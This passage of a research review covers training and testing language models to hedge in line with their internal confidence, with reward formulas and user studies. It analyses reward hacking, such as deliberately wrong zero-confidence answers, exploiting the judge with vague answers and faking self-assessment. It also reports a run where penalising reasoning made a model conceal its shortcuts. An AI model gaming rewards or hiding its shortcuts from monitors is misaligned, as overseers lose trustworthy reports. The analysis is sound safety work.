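| | Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | Steering (Ji and colleagues) | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Ability to retrain the model | Hidden states while it writes | Its answers |
| Preparation | 15 hours to make the data and 2.5 to train a model, on one GPU | Finding a direction and training a detector | Building a list of hedges and fitting a correction |
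| Extra work per answer | None | Repeated sampling, or a probe | 20 samples and a rewrite |
| Wording | A few set phrases | The model's own | Chosen by an editing model from five suggestions |
| Other datasets | Faithfulness of 0.76 and 0.77, against 0.78 on PopQA | Direction works almost as well | Calibration error still falls |

Fine-tuning looks best for a developer who can retrain the model and has many users, since it needs no extra computation per answer. Tao and colleagues also had some success fine-tuning on their dataset of hedged sentences. Steering is easier to adjust or switch off. It can use a probe instead of repeated sampling, but on PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B then made confident errors in 29.7% of answers, compared with 21.6% with repeated sampling.

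Rewriting suits someone who uses a model through a commercial service and has no access to its internals. Metacognitive prompts also work without that access and are cheaper, but they give less control over which hedge the model uses.

These comparisons are rough because the three studies measured different things. All three used short, mostly factual questions, and none tested essays, advice or conversation.

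### Does it matter where the hedge comes from?

Someone could object that an added "probably" gives the result of an outside procedure, and that the model itself may not have detected any uncertainty. The word would then be like a nurse reading out a patient's temperature, rather than the patient saying "I feel hot."

The objection clearly applies to rewriting, where the model never writes the hedge. It is weaker for fine-tuning. After training, the model no longer has ten answers to compare, so its hedge has to be based on whatever its hidden states contain. The model could still rely on a shortcut, such as sounding doubtful about every obscure film. Lin and colleagues tested for shortcuts by predicting GPT-3's accuracy from simple features such as the size of the numbers. These features predicted accuracy less well than GPT-3's stated confidence did on multiplication and division, but about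 as well on the questions with several right answers.

There is better evidence that models do some monitoring of their own. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B's hidden states just after it had answered a question, before any request for a confidence rating. When they replaced the hidden state after a confident answer with one from an unconfident answer to a different question, the model stated lower confidence, although its question and answer were unchanged. Hidden states at this point explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether this counts as introspection in a strong sense.

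One reply to the objection is that a reader may need only the correlation. Someone deciding whether to look up an answer wants to know whether answers with "probably" are less reliable, no matter who added the word. If Koriat is right, human doubt also rests on indirect evidence, and relying on it is not so different from counting a model's answers.

This reply seems right for a single answer, but the source of the hedge affects what else the model can do. If the hedge was added by rewriting the model's answer, the model has no record of the measurement and may make up a reason when a user asks why it is unsure. It also can't use the measurement to decide, for example, to search for the answer before replying. The whole system may still give honest answers, but calling the model itself honest would be misleading.

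### Signs that the match has broken

Repeated stock phrases are the easiest failure to notice. A model trained by Faithful Uncertainty Tuning may begin many answers with "It is very likely that", and readers may start to ignore the phrase. When Eikema and colleagues replaced their original hedges with phrases such as "maybe" and "good chance", or mixed the two sets, faithfulness rose slightly to 0.80, so more varied wording needn't make the hedges less accurate.

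Some hedges may also be less reliable than others. For OLMo 2 13B, "very likely" was off from the model's confidence by more than half the scale in 8 of about 70 answers, compared with 13 of about 316 for "impossible". Most of the "very likely" errors must have overstated the model's confidence, which is more dangerous for a reader than understating it.

On unfamiliar questions, a model may keep hedging at the level that suited its training, as GPT-3 did when given easier arithmetic. This may not show up in an average. On MMLU, rewriting gpt-oss-20b's answers using token probabilities slightly reduced the calibration error, from 0.152 to 0.138, but more than doubled Yeh and colleagues' measure of how badly the wording conflicted with the truth, from 0.58 to 1.33.

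A developer can check for this by sampling repeated answers to the new kind of question and comparing the model's confidence behind each hedge. If the model is equally confident when it uses "very likely" and "possible", those hedges no longer indicate its confidence on such questions. The developer should repeat the check after any further training, because the model's answers may change while its hedging stays the same. Eikema and colleagues started from versions of their models that had not yet gone through preference training, so their results don't show whether the hedges would still match the models' confidence afterward.

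## Rewarding honest hedges through reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning shows a model examples of well-chosen hedges, while reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers train reasoning models this way, so they could add a term for honest confidence to a score they already compute. The risk is that the model learns whatever raises its score, which may not be what the developer intended.

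### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing scores higher on average even when p is 0.01. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proves more generally that declining to answer is never the best response under any mix of right-or-wrong graders.

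This kind of grading gives "possibly hockey" and "hockey" the same point, so it doesn't penalize hedges, but it also gives the model no reason to match them to its uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues found that only one of the popular leaderboard tests they reviewed, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give none, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

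Deducting points for wrong answers helps. If a wrong answer costs d points, a guess beats declining only when

p − d(1 − p) > 0, or equivalently p > d/(1 + d).

If the model loses one point for a wrong answer, as in the index from Artificial Analysis, it should answer when it is more than 50% sure. A three-point deduction raises the threshold to 75%. But the model still scores best by giving the same plain answer whether it is 76% or 99% sure. To reward the model for expressing degrees of doubt, the score has to depend on how sure the answer sounds.

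### A score that honest confidence maximises

The Brier score does this. Let v be the confidence that an answer expresses, and let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is (v − a)². If the true probability of being right is p, the expected loss is

p(v − 1)² + (1 − p)v² = (v − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on v, and the first is smallest when v = p. The model therefore does best by stating its true probability, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

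The same reasoning works for words if each hedge stands for a known probability. Suppose readers take "almost certainly" to mean 0.95, "probably" to mean 0.7 and "possibly" to mean 0.4. The table gives the expected loss for each hedge, with the lowest in bold.

| True probability of being right | "Almost certainly" (0.95) | "Probably" (0.7) | "Possibly" (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | **0.0925** | 0.13 | 0.34 |
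| 0.6 | 0.3625 | **0.25** | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.6325 | 0.37 | **0.22** |

The best hedge is the one whose meaning is closest to p. The model should switch from "possibly" to "probably" at 0.55, and from "probably" to "almost certainly" at 0.825.

If the loss were the distance between v and a rather than the square of that distance, the expected losses at p = 0.6 would be 0.41 for "almost certainly", 0.46 for "probably" and 0.52 for "possibly", so a model that was only 60% sure would learn to sound certain.

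The Brier score barely distinguishes neighbouring hedges. When an answer has a 0.6 probability of being right, the average loss for "probably" is only 0.03 lower than for "possibly", while the loss for a single "probably" is 0.09 if the answer is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. A model needs many answers to learn such a small difference, and it may never learn it for a hedge it seldom uses.

### Two methods that need an answer key

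Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, train a model to state a numerical confidence in an answer it has already written. The reward depends on that number and on whether the answer is correct. They chose reinforcement learning because nobody can observe the true probability that a particular answer is right. Training on examples therefore requires an invented target, such as the one Lin and colleagues used, the model's success rate on a whole type of arithmetic question. With a suitable reward, the model can learn just from whether each answer was right or wrong.

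Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model produce the answer and its confidence q together. The reward is

R = a − (q − a)².

A right answer given with full confidence receives a reward of 1, and a wrong one receives −1. Suppose the model's answer, "hockey", has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 60% confidence, the reward is 0.84 when the answer is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it states 100% confidence, the average is 0.20. In general, if p is the chance of being right and q is the stated confidence, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)², which is higher when the model is right more often and when it states its confidence accurately.

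Rewarding a model for both correct answers and accurate confidence can backfire, because the model chooses its answer as well as its stated confidence. It can make its confidence perfectly accurate by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. The scoring rule determines whether this earns more reward than trying to answer correctly.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no limit, so under the logarithmic score a model can sometimes earn more by deliberately giving an invalid answer with zero confidence. Such an answer earns 0 under either rule. Under the Brier version, an honest attempt earns p² on average, where p is the model's chance of being right, and p² is never negative. Under the logarithmic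 version, with natural logarithms, an honest attempt earns −0.19 on average when p is 0.5, and the invalid answer earns more whenever p is below about 0.65.

But a bounded penalty isn't enough on its own. If a developer doubled the weight of the Brier penalty to make the model more careful, the expected reward for an honest attempt would be p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below 0.5, so the trap would return for every question the model would probably get wrong. *Rewarding Doubt* largely avoids the problem by fixing the answer before the model states its confidence.

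### Accuracy or internal confidence?

Both methods train a model to state confidence that matches how often it is right. A faithfulness reward instead trains the model to state confidence that matches its internal confidence, usually measured as the share of repeated answers that agree. The two kinds of reward favor the same stated confidence when a model's answers agree with each other about as often as they are right, and conflict otherwise.

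Suppose a model gives the same answer 90% of the time on some group of questions but is right only 60% of the time. The accuracy reward is highest when the model states 60% confidence, while the faithfulness reward is highest when it states 90%.

The faithful 0.9 is the honest statement of the two, but the conflict may partly come from how researchers measure confidence. If a model can learn to say "60%" on just those questions where it repeats the same answer but tends to be wrong, then something in its hidden states must distinguish those questions, and repeated sampling has missed it. In that case, it is debatable which number better reflects the model's own uncertainty.

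An accuracy reward requires questions with known answers, which rules out much of what people ask chatbots. A faithfulness reward works without known answers, but it requires sampling the model repeatedly throughout training.

### Rewarding faithfulness directly

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues published reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback, a method built mainly around faithfulness. The model learns to write a confidence score from 0 to 1 after each sentence, and a second model later turns the scores into hedges.

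For each training question, the model writes 32 answers, which are both scored and used to estimate its internal confidence. In the table, c is the stated confidence in a sentence, g is the internal confidence, and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Part of the reward | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 1 − (c − g)², averaged over sentences | 12 |
| Calibration | 1 − (average c − a)² | 1 |
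| Accuracy | a | 1 |
| Correct format | 1 if perfect, otherwise −1 | 3 |
| Partial format errors | from 0 down to −1 | 3 |

The small calibration term conflicts slightly with faithfulness. For a one-sentence answer with g = 0.9, from a group of questions the model gets right 60% of the time, the total reward is highest at c = 0.88.

Liu and colleagues say that no unfaithful answer can receive a higher reward than a faithful one, but their formulas don't quite guarantee this. Without the format rewards, a right answer with c = 0.85 and g = 0.6 scores 13.23, while a wrong answer with c and g both at 0.2 scores 12.96. The squared penalty is small for moderate gaps, so the reward for being right can outweigh the penalty for overstating confidence by a quarter of the scale.

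Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for its group. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The new idea is to adjust the advantage by how well the model judges its own faithfulness. After each answer, a separate prompt asks the model how confident it is that the confidence it expressed matches its internal confidence. Its reply, F_pred, is a number from 0 to 1. The true figure, F_gold, is the share of sentences where c and g differ by less than 0.1. The quality of the self-judgment is

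Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_gold)².

Let f be the weighted faithfulness reward, o the sum of the other weighted rewards, and f̄ and ō their group averages. The adjusted advantage is

A = (o − ō) + (f − f̄)(1 + Z) if f > f̄, and
A = (o − ō) + (f − f̄) otherwise.

Suppose the model answers "hockey" with c = 0.6 and g = 0.65, and the answer is right and correctly formatted. Then f = 12 × (1 − 0.0025) = 11.97, and o = 0.84 + 1 + 3 = 4.84. If the group averages of f and o are 11.37 and 4.34, the ordinary advantage is 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10.

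The one sentence is within 0.1, so F_gold is 1. If the model predicted 0.8, Z is 0.96 and the adjusted advantage is 0.50 + 0.60 × 1.96 = 1.68. If it predicted 0.2, Z is 0.36 and the advantage is 1.32. The adjustment can at most double the credit for above-average faithfulness, and it never gives a less faithful answer extra credit because the model correctly predicted that the answer was unfaithful.

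How this works is clearer than why it should help. Liu and colleagues argue that a model that can judge its performance is better able to improve it, and report that Z rises during training. But if a model always predicted near-perfect faithfulness, its Z would also rise as its answers became more faithful. Some of the increase may therefore reflect better answers rather than better self-knowledge.

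### From numbers to hedges

The second stage uses human ratings from two collections of hedges, including the one by Tao and colleagues. Liu and colleagues sorted the hedges by rating into bands 0.05 wide. For each sentence, a program draws 20 hedges at random from the band that matches the stated confidence. An editing model then chooses among them and rewrites the answer in a requested style.

They kept this stage separate because reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few phrases, and faithfulness scores don't penalize repetition. A developer can also change the style without retraining the model. But the trained model never learns to hedge in words, so its hedges depend on an editor, as in the rewriting method by Yeh and colleagues.

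### Results on ten tasks

Liu and colleagues tested the method on factual questions, science, mathematics and other tasks. The table shows averages over ten tasks for two 8-billion-parameter models. The faithfulness score is cMFG*, the version that covers only the confidence levels a model reaches.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B faithfulness | Qwen3-8B accuracy |
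|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Metacognitive prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| The same, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

These are the highest faithfulness scores in this comparison, and they exceed the 0.75 that a constant hedge can reach when confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The trained models also did well at every level of confidence on PopQA, where the original models had struggled most when they were unsure. A score of 0.84 still means that stated and internal confidence differ by 0.16 on average, although sampling noise accounts for some of that.

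Much larger models scored lower when given only a metacognitive prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61. Neither had been trained for this test, which shows how much specific training matters.

The gain of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning comes from Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.83 instead of 0.51. For Llama the gain was 9%. Standard training left Qwen slightly less faithful than it was before training. The standard-trained Qwen reached 0.75 on PopQA, the set it trained on, but only 0.20 on HaluEval. Liu and colleagues report that standard training often made models write gibberish after an unfinished tag, and that neither tuning nor a specific penalty fixed this. The 63% gain may therefore come more from avoiding a failed training run than from self-knowledge.

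The claim that the method generalises from a single dataset also needs qualifying. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers briefly fine-tuned the models to teach them the format, using 200 questions from each of the ten tasks, labelled with the model's measured internal confidence. When they skipped this step, Qwen's average faithfulness was about 0.69 instead of 0.83, while Llama's was still about 0.8. So Llama seems to generalise to new tasks, but Qwen depended heavily on having seen examples of them.

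### What the ablations show

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to see what it contributes. In early ablations with Llama on PopQA, removing the accuracy reward cut accuracy from 39% to 27%. Removing the calibration reward lowered faithfulness slightly, from 0.65 to 0.62. Faithfulness also fell when the researchers changed the weight of the faithfulness reward from 12 to either 5 or 25.

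Llama's results in the full method were sensitive to details:

| Change to the method | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 41% |
| Multiply by Z instead of 1 + Z | 0.69 | 17% |
| Adjust the whole advantage, not just the faithfulness part | 0.71 | 17% |
| Count a sentence as faithful only within 0.05 | 0.74 | 28% |
| Use the plain difference in Z instead of its square | 0.77 | 38% |

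Some of the method's lead may be chance. As the researchers made the penalty in Z harsher, faithfulness went from 0.84 to 0.77 to 0.62, then back up to 0.74, which is hard to explain by the penalty alone. Repeating each run several times would show how much of the lead is due to chance.

The choice of training questions also mattered. The researchers asked each model to rate how well its own hedging matched its confidence, then trained it on the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest. Llama scored 0.84 when trained on these questions and 0.79 when trained on questions where its measured faithfulness was worst.

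### How a reward can go wrong

A model can score fairly well by hedging every answer equally. Suppose it has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 30% chance on the rest. If it always states 60% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated overall and its average Brier loss is 0.24. Always claiming certainty would give a loss of 0.40, and stating the correct probability for each kind of question would give 0.15. The constant answer therefore achieves most of the possible improvement, and a model that has difficulty telling the two kinds apart may not improve further.

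The faithfulness reward imposes an even smaller penalty. If internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that always states 0.5 loses, on average, only one of the twelve available points.

A model can also make its words faithful by changing its confidence to match them. Suppose it always claims certainty, and answers a question with "lacrosse" 60% of the time and "hockey", the correct answer, 40% of the time. With the weights above and ignoring format, a "lacrosse" answer gets a reward of 10.08 and a "hockey" answer gets 9.68. Training favours the wrong answer because it is more common. The model's certainty becomes faithful as "lacrosse" takes over, but this also makes its mistake permanent.

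The reverse can happen to a model that always sounds doubtful. If it states a confidence of 0.4 every time, the faithfulness reward favours answers that only 40% of its other answers agree with, which pushes the model away from its most common answer. This would make the model less sure, moving its actual confidence towards what it states. The accuracy reward counteracts both effects, and the rise in accuracy in the main experiments suggests that it usually outweighed them.

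Liu and colleagues also tried using Z as a separate reward instead of adjusting the advantage. One variant reached a faithfulness of 0.83 for Llama, almost the same as the main method. But accuracy fell from the original 31% to 22%, which a developer who looked only at faithfulness would have missed.

Liu and colleagues point out that a model can exploit that separate reward in another way. It can state confidences that are plainly wrong and then predict that they are wrong, which earns the full reward for self-knowledge.

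Finally, a model can exploit the judge, a second language model that decides whether answers are right and whether they agree with each other. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. Vague answers are also a risk. "It is a team sport" is consistent with both hockey and lacrosse, so its measured confidence would be close to 1, and the model could sound certain without penalty while telling the reader almost nothing.

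The editing stage can hide some of these problems because the editor is instructed to leave out gibberish. Someone who reads only the finished text might not notice that the underlying model has begun to break down.

### Pressure on words alone

A reward that depends only on a model's wording can make the model less open. Google accidentally produced an example in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run penalized shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without properly doing the task, and the penalty could affect the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions.

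Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions stayed about level, so the pressure on the reasoning probably made the model mention its shortcuts less often.

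The same thing could easily happen to expressions of doubt, although this was one small run and it involved shortcuts rather than hedges. If raters mark down "I'm not sure", training can remove the phrase without changing the model's uncertainty. A bonus for sounding modest would add the phrase to answers the model is confident in. The Brier and faithfulness rewards are safer because the same hedge can gain or lose points depending on the outcome or on the model's measured confidence.

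Developers may need the hesitations in a reasoning model's trace to check the hedge in its final answer. Rewarding the trace for sounding suitably doubtful would make those hesitations less useful as evidence, which is a reason to score only the confidence in the final answer.

### Checks after training

A rise in the training reward can't show which of these things has happened. A developer can find out with a few separate tests:

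1. Measure internal confidence on the same questions before and after training. If the stated confidence barely moved but the repeated answers became more uniform or more scattered, the model has adjusted its confidence to its words.
2. Report accuracy, refusals and the length and specificity of answers beside faithfulness. Lower accuracy or vaguer answers may be the price of the better score.
3. Rule out a constant hedge, as with any faithfulness score, and do so separately for answers the model is unsure of, since there are often few of them.
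4. Test on kinds of question that appeared in no stage of training, including any early round that only taught the format.
5. Use a different judge from the one in training, and have people read a sample of the raw answers before any editing, especially those with the highest rewards.
6. Remove the instruction to express confidence, then try users who ask for a firm answer or say what they hope to hear. Liu and colleagues trained and tested their models with a prompt that described the confidence scale in detail, so their results don't show how the models behave without it.
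7. Train the model more than once with different random seeds, and compare the results.

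## Do readers take a model's hedges as meant?

Even if a model's hedges reflect its internal confidence, they don't help readers who skip over or misread words like "probably". In user studies, people generally take hedges as signs of doubt. Whether this improves their decisions depends on which answers are hedged and whether people can check the answers.

### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

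Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people in the US answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. They registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance. Three groups saw answers from a fictional search assistant, which were adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot. Half of the assistant's answers were wrong. One group saw plain answers. For the other two, half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A fourth group had no assistant. Everyone could search the web.

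| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the assistant | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Confidence in its answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Willingness to use it (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |
| Gave the correct answer | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |

First-person hedges made people agree with the assistant less, trust its answers less and answer more accurately. With impersonal hedges, all three changes were smaller and could have been due to chance.

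The evidence that only first-person hedges work is weak. When Kim and colleagues compared first-person and impersonal hedges directly, only willingness to use the assistant differed significantly. Agreement fell more from unhedged to hedged answers in the impersonal group (from 85% to 71%) than in the first-person group (from 80% to 73%).

The hedges in this experiment carried no information, because the researchers placed them without regard to whether the answer was right. They still did more good than harm. A first-person hedge raised participants' accuracy from 44% to 52% when the assistant was wrong and lowered it only from 92% to 89% when the assistant was right. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check. Participants reported doing their own web search for 34% of answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without. So better accuracy alone isn't evidence that readers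 learn from where a model puts its hedges, since random warnings can also improve accuracy.

Most participants understood the hedges roughly as intended. Of the 186 who saw them, 102 thought the assistant couldn't answer that particular question. A few suspected motives such as avoiding liability or trying "to appear more human".

### What people think a model knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers pick up a model's confidence. They showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing.

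In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at three lengths. Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, readers' ratings were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, for all three models. This was a simulation, since no participant dealt with a model that hedged honestly throughout. The prompts also changed the content of the explanations as well as their tone. When GPT-3.5 was prompted to sound unsure about a correct physics answer, it added a spurious reason for doubt, that two carts stuck together might move in different directions.

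Matching the model's wording to its confidence didn't make people's own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell which answers were doubtful but didn't know better ones. Kim's participants could search the web, which may explain why hedges improved their answers.

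Similar phrases can also produce quite different reactions. Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on 52% of answers with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's", but only 4% with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences may be noise.

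### Hedges in the wrong places

Newer studies show what happens when readers believe badly placed hedges. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 people saw recorded moves from a puzzle in which GPT-4.1 placed pieces according to a person's instructions. Only 36% of the moves were right. Participants took the instructor's place and decided whether to accept each one.

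| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% | 1 |
| The same, with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 22 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 37 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| Original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% | 35 |

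The researchers used the correct answers to place the hedges in the third row, and these hedges helped people about as much as seeing the board. In the fourth row, a hedge appeared whenever the model's stated beliefs about which piece was meant were spread widely enough. The wording was the same in both conditions, and participants thought the model sounded about equally unsure, so they read both sets of hedges as meant. But the model's uncertainty was almost useless for spotting errors on these moves. When a hedge fell on a correct move, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%.

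Hedges based on the model's uncertainty were clearly worse than well-placed ones. They also looked worse than no hedges, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) similarly found that low or miscalibrated confidence led people to reject even accurate advice.

Missing hedges are a problem too. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 64% of hedged answers were wrong, but so were 40% of unhedged ones. A reader who checked only the hedged answers would miss about three quarters of the errors.

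### Can a hedge make a wrong answer more persuasive?

In *Evaluating the Impact of Behavioral Nudges on Students' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen and Do found that hedging failed to protect students from a wrong answer. They gave 151 students in Hanoi one reading question with four options. An AI-written response recommended the same wrong option every time. Of the 49 students who saw an assertive version straight away, 45% chose the correct option, compared with 30% of the 30 who saw a hesitant version. Nguyen and Do suggest that a speaker who admits doubt can seem modest and thoughtful, and so more believable.

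This is weak evidence that hedging persuades. The test used a single question, and a gap of this size between such small groups could easily be due to chance. If the hesitant version had been more persuasive, the extra errors should have gone mainly to the option it recommended. That option's share rose only 5 points, from 35% to 40%, while the two options nobody recommended gained 10 points combined. The hesitant wording may simply have confused people. Nguyen and Do also didn't measure how modest or trustworthy the response seemed.

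Hedging could plausibly make readers trust a model more. Nguyen and Do cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which people trusted medium expressions of uncertainty more than low or high ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which showing uncertainty token by token also made people agree with the AI more often, but doesn't seem to have helped them find errors.

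Kim's results offer little sign that hedging some answers makes the unhedged ones more convincing. When the assistant gave a wrong answer without a hedge, participants who saw impersonal hedges on other answers were right 33% of the time, the same as those who never saw a hedge. Those who saw first-person hedges on other answers were right 44% of the time, so first-person hedges may have made people more careful in general.

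Current evidence suggests that hedges usually make readers rely less on an answer. Developers should still test for the opposite effect, especially when mild hedges accompany a fluent argument.

### Getting to know a speaker

In conversation, people learn how a speaker hesitates, and they remember who was confidently wrong. Under the right conditions, they can also learn to interpret a machine's stated confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people use an AI's stated percentage confidence to judge whether it was right, with feedback after each of 50 trials. People's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten when the AI was overconfident, and from 62% to 88% when it was underconfident.

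Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple equation. If the AI states confidence c, a person believes it has a probability v of being right, where

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w · log[c / (1 − c)].

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. After each trial, both values shift in proportion to the gap between v and the outcome. With the average starting values, about b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, a person would take a stated 50% to mean 65% and a stated 10% to mean 29%. So people may at first trust an AI too much when it expresses doubt.

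When higher stated confidence meant lower accuracy, 44% of participants never learned this relationship. The other conditions were much easier than interpreting a chatbot's hedges, because the AI's stated confidence was a very good guide to its accuracy, the meaning of that confidence stayed fixed, and participants got immediate feedback.

Without feedback, people may not learn at all whether a model is reliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the right model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. People usually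 ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they often get no feedback.

A chatbot's hedges also change meaning in ways that a friend's usually don't. Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a word such as "probably" depends heavily on the task, so a user who learns what the word means on one kind of question may misread it on another. An update can change how the model hedges without the user noticing.

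Holding a model to account is harder as well, because a user's distrust does nothing to its wording unless the developer hears of it and retrains the model. Users may also struggle to tell what went wrong. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants noticed when the model was often wrong, but they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations. (The researchers had in fact told it to argue for wrong answers.)

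### Voices that say "um"

A voice assistant can hesitate as well as hedge. An artificial "um" before a factual answer would probably make the assistant sound unsure, since listeners have taken hesitations as signs of doubt or ignorance even when researchers edited or scripted them.

Those experiments all used human voices, though, and listeners also adjust to what they think is causing a hesitation. They might discount a hesitation if they know the assistant says "um" for effect or if they blame a slow connection.

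Adding "um" to make an assistant sound natural makes the word a less informative sign of uncertainty. Suppose an assistant has low internal confidence in 20% of its answers, and says "um" before 40% of those and 5% of the rest. When it says "um", there is a 67% chance that its confidence is low. If a designer adds "um" at random to 30% of the answers that lacked one, that chance falls to 30%, closer to the 20% rate across all answers.

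How listeners respond to this would depend on whether they find out which answers were right. With regular feedback, they should learn to ignore the "um", much as w would shrink towards zero in the equation above. Without feedback, they may keep doubting answers for no reason. The damage would probably be limited to that assistant, since listeners keep track of what individual speakers know, but many assistants with the same habit might weaken the cue for other speakers too.

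Some fillers are defensible. Silence on a telephone line can sound like a dropped call or an invitation to speak, so an assistant can say "um" to let the caller know that an answer is coming. Clark and Fox Tree argue that people use "um" to announce a delay. If an assistant says it only when it needs more time, the "um" is an honest sign of delay. It may also be a rough sign of difficulty, because some reasoning models take longer on questions where confidence is low.

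If the only purpose is to hold the turn in conversation, "let me check" or a soft tone would do that with less risk of suggesting doubt than "um". In Corley and Hartsuiker's experiment, an artificial tone helped listeners recognise the next word at least as well as "um" did. A designer who wants to keep "um" should tie it to measured delay or low internal confidence, not add it at random.

### How to test readers

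A tester should start with real questions from several kinds of task, collect the model's answers, and measure its internal confidence in each one. The sample should include plenty of low-confidence answers and unhedged wrong answers, since readers need the most help with these.

Each answer needs three versions: one with the model's own hedges, one with no hedges, and one with hedges randomly reassigned from other answers in the same task. Random hedges can improve participants' accuracy just by making them more careful, and the shuffled version controls for this. The facts and length should stay the same across versions. Each participant should see the same type of version throughout and shouldn't learn which answers were right until the end.

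| What to collect | Compare it with | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| How sure the model sounds, from 0 to 100 | Its internal confidence | Ratings rise with confidence within every task, and match it better than with shuffled hedges |
| How likely the answer is to be right, from 0 to 100 | Whether it is right | A higher AUROC than with no hedges or shuffled hedges |
| Whether the reader would accept, check or reject it | Whether it is right | Readers accept fewer wrong answers and nearly as many right ones |
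| The reader's final answer, with web search allowed | The answer key | More correct answers than with either other version |

Poelitz and colleagues asked readers to rate both how sure a model sounds and whether they think it is right, because a reader may notice that a model sounds sure and still think it is wrong.

For the third row, the tester should subtract the acceptance rate for wrong answers from the rate for right ones, as Poelitz and colleagues did. If hedges lower both rates from 80% to 60%, people rely on the model less but are no better at choosing when to rely on it. To detect a 10-point improvement in this difference, the tester needs roughly 780 judgments of right answers and 780 of wrong answers for each version, and more if each person judges many answers.

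Readers can't be expected to get more from the hedges than the model's confidence contains. For the second row, a useful summary is therefore the share of the gap that the hedges close:

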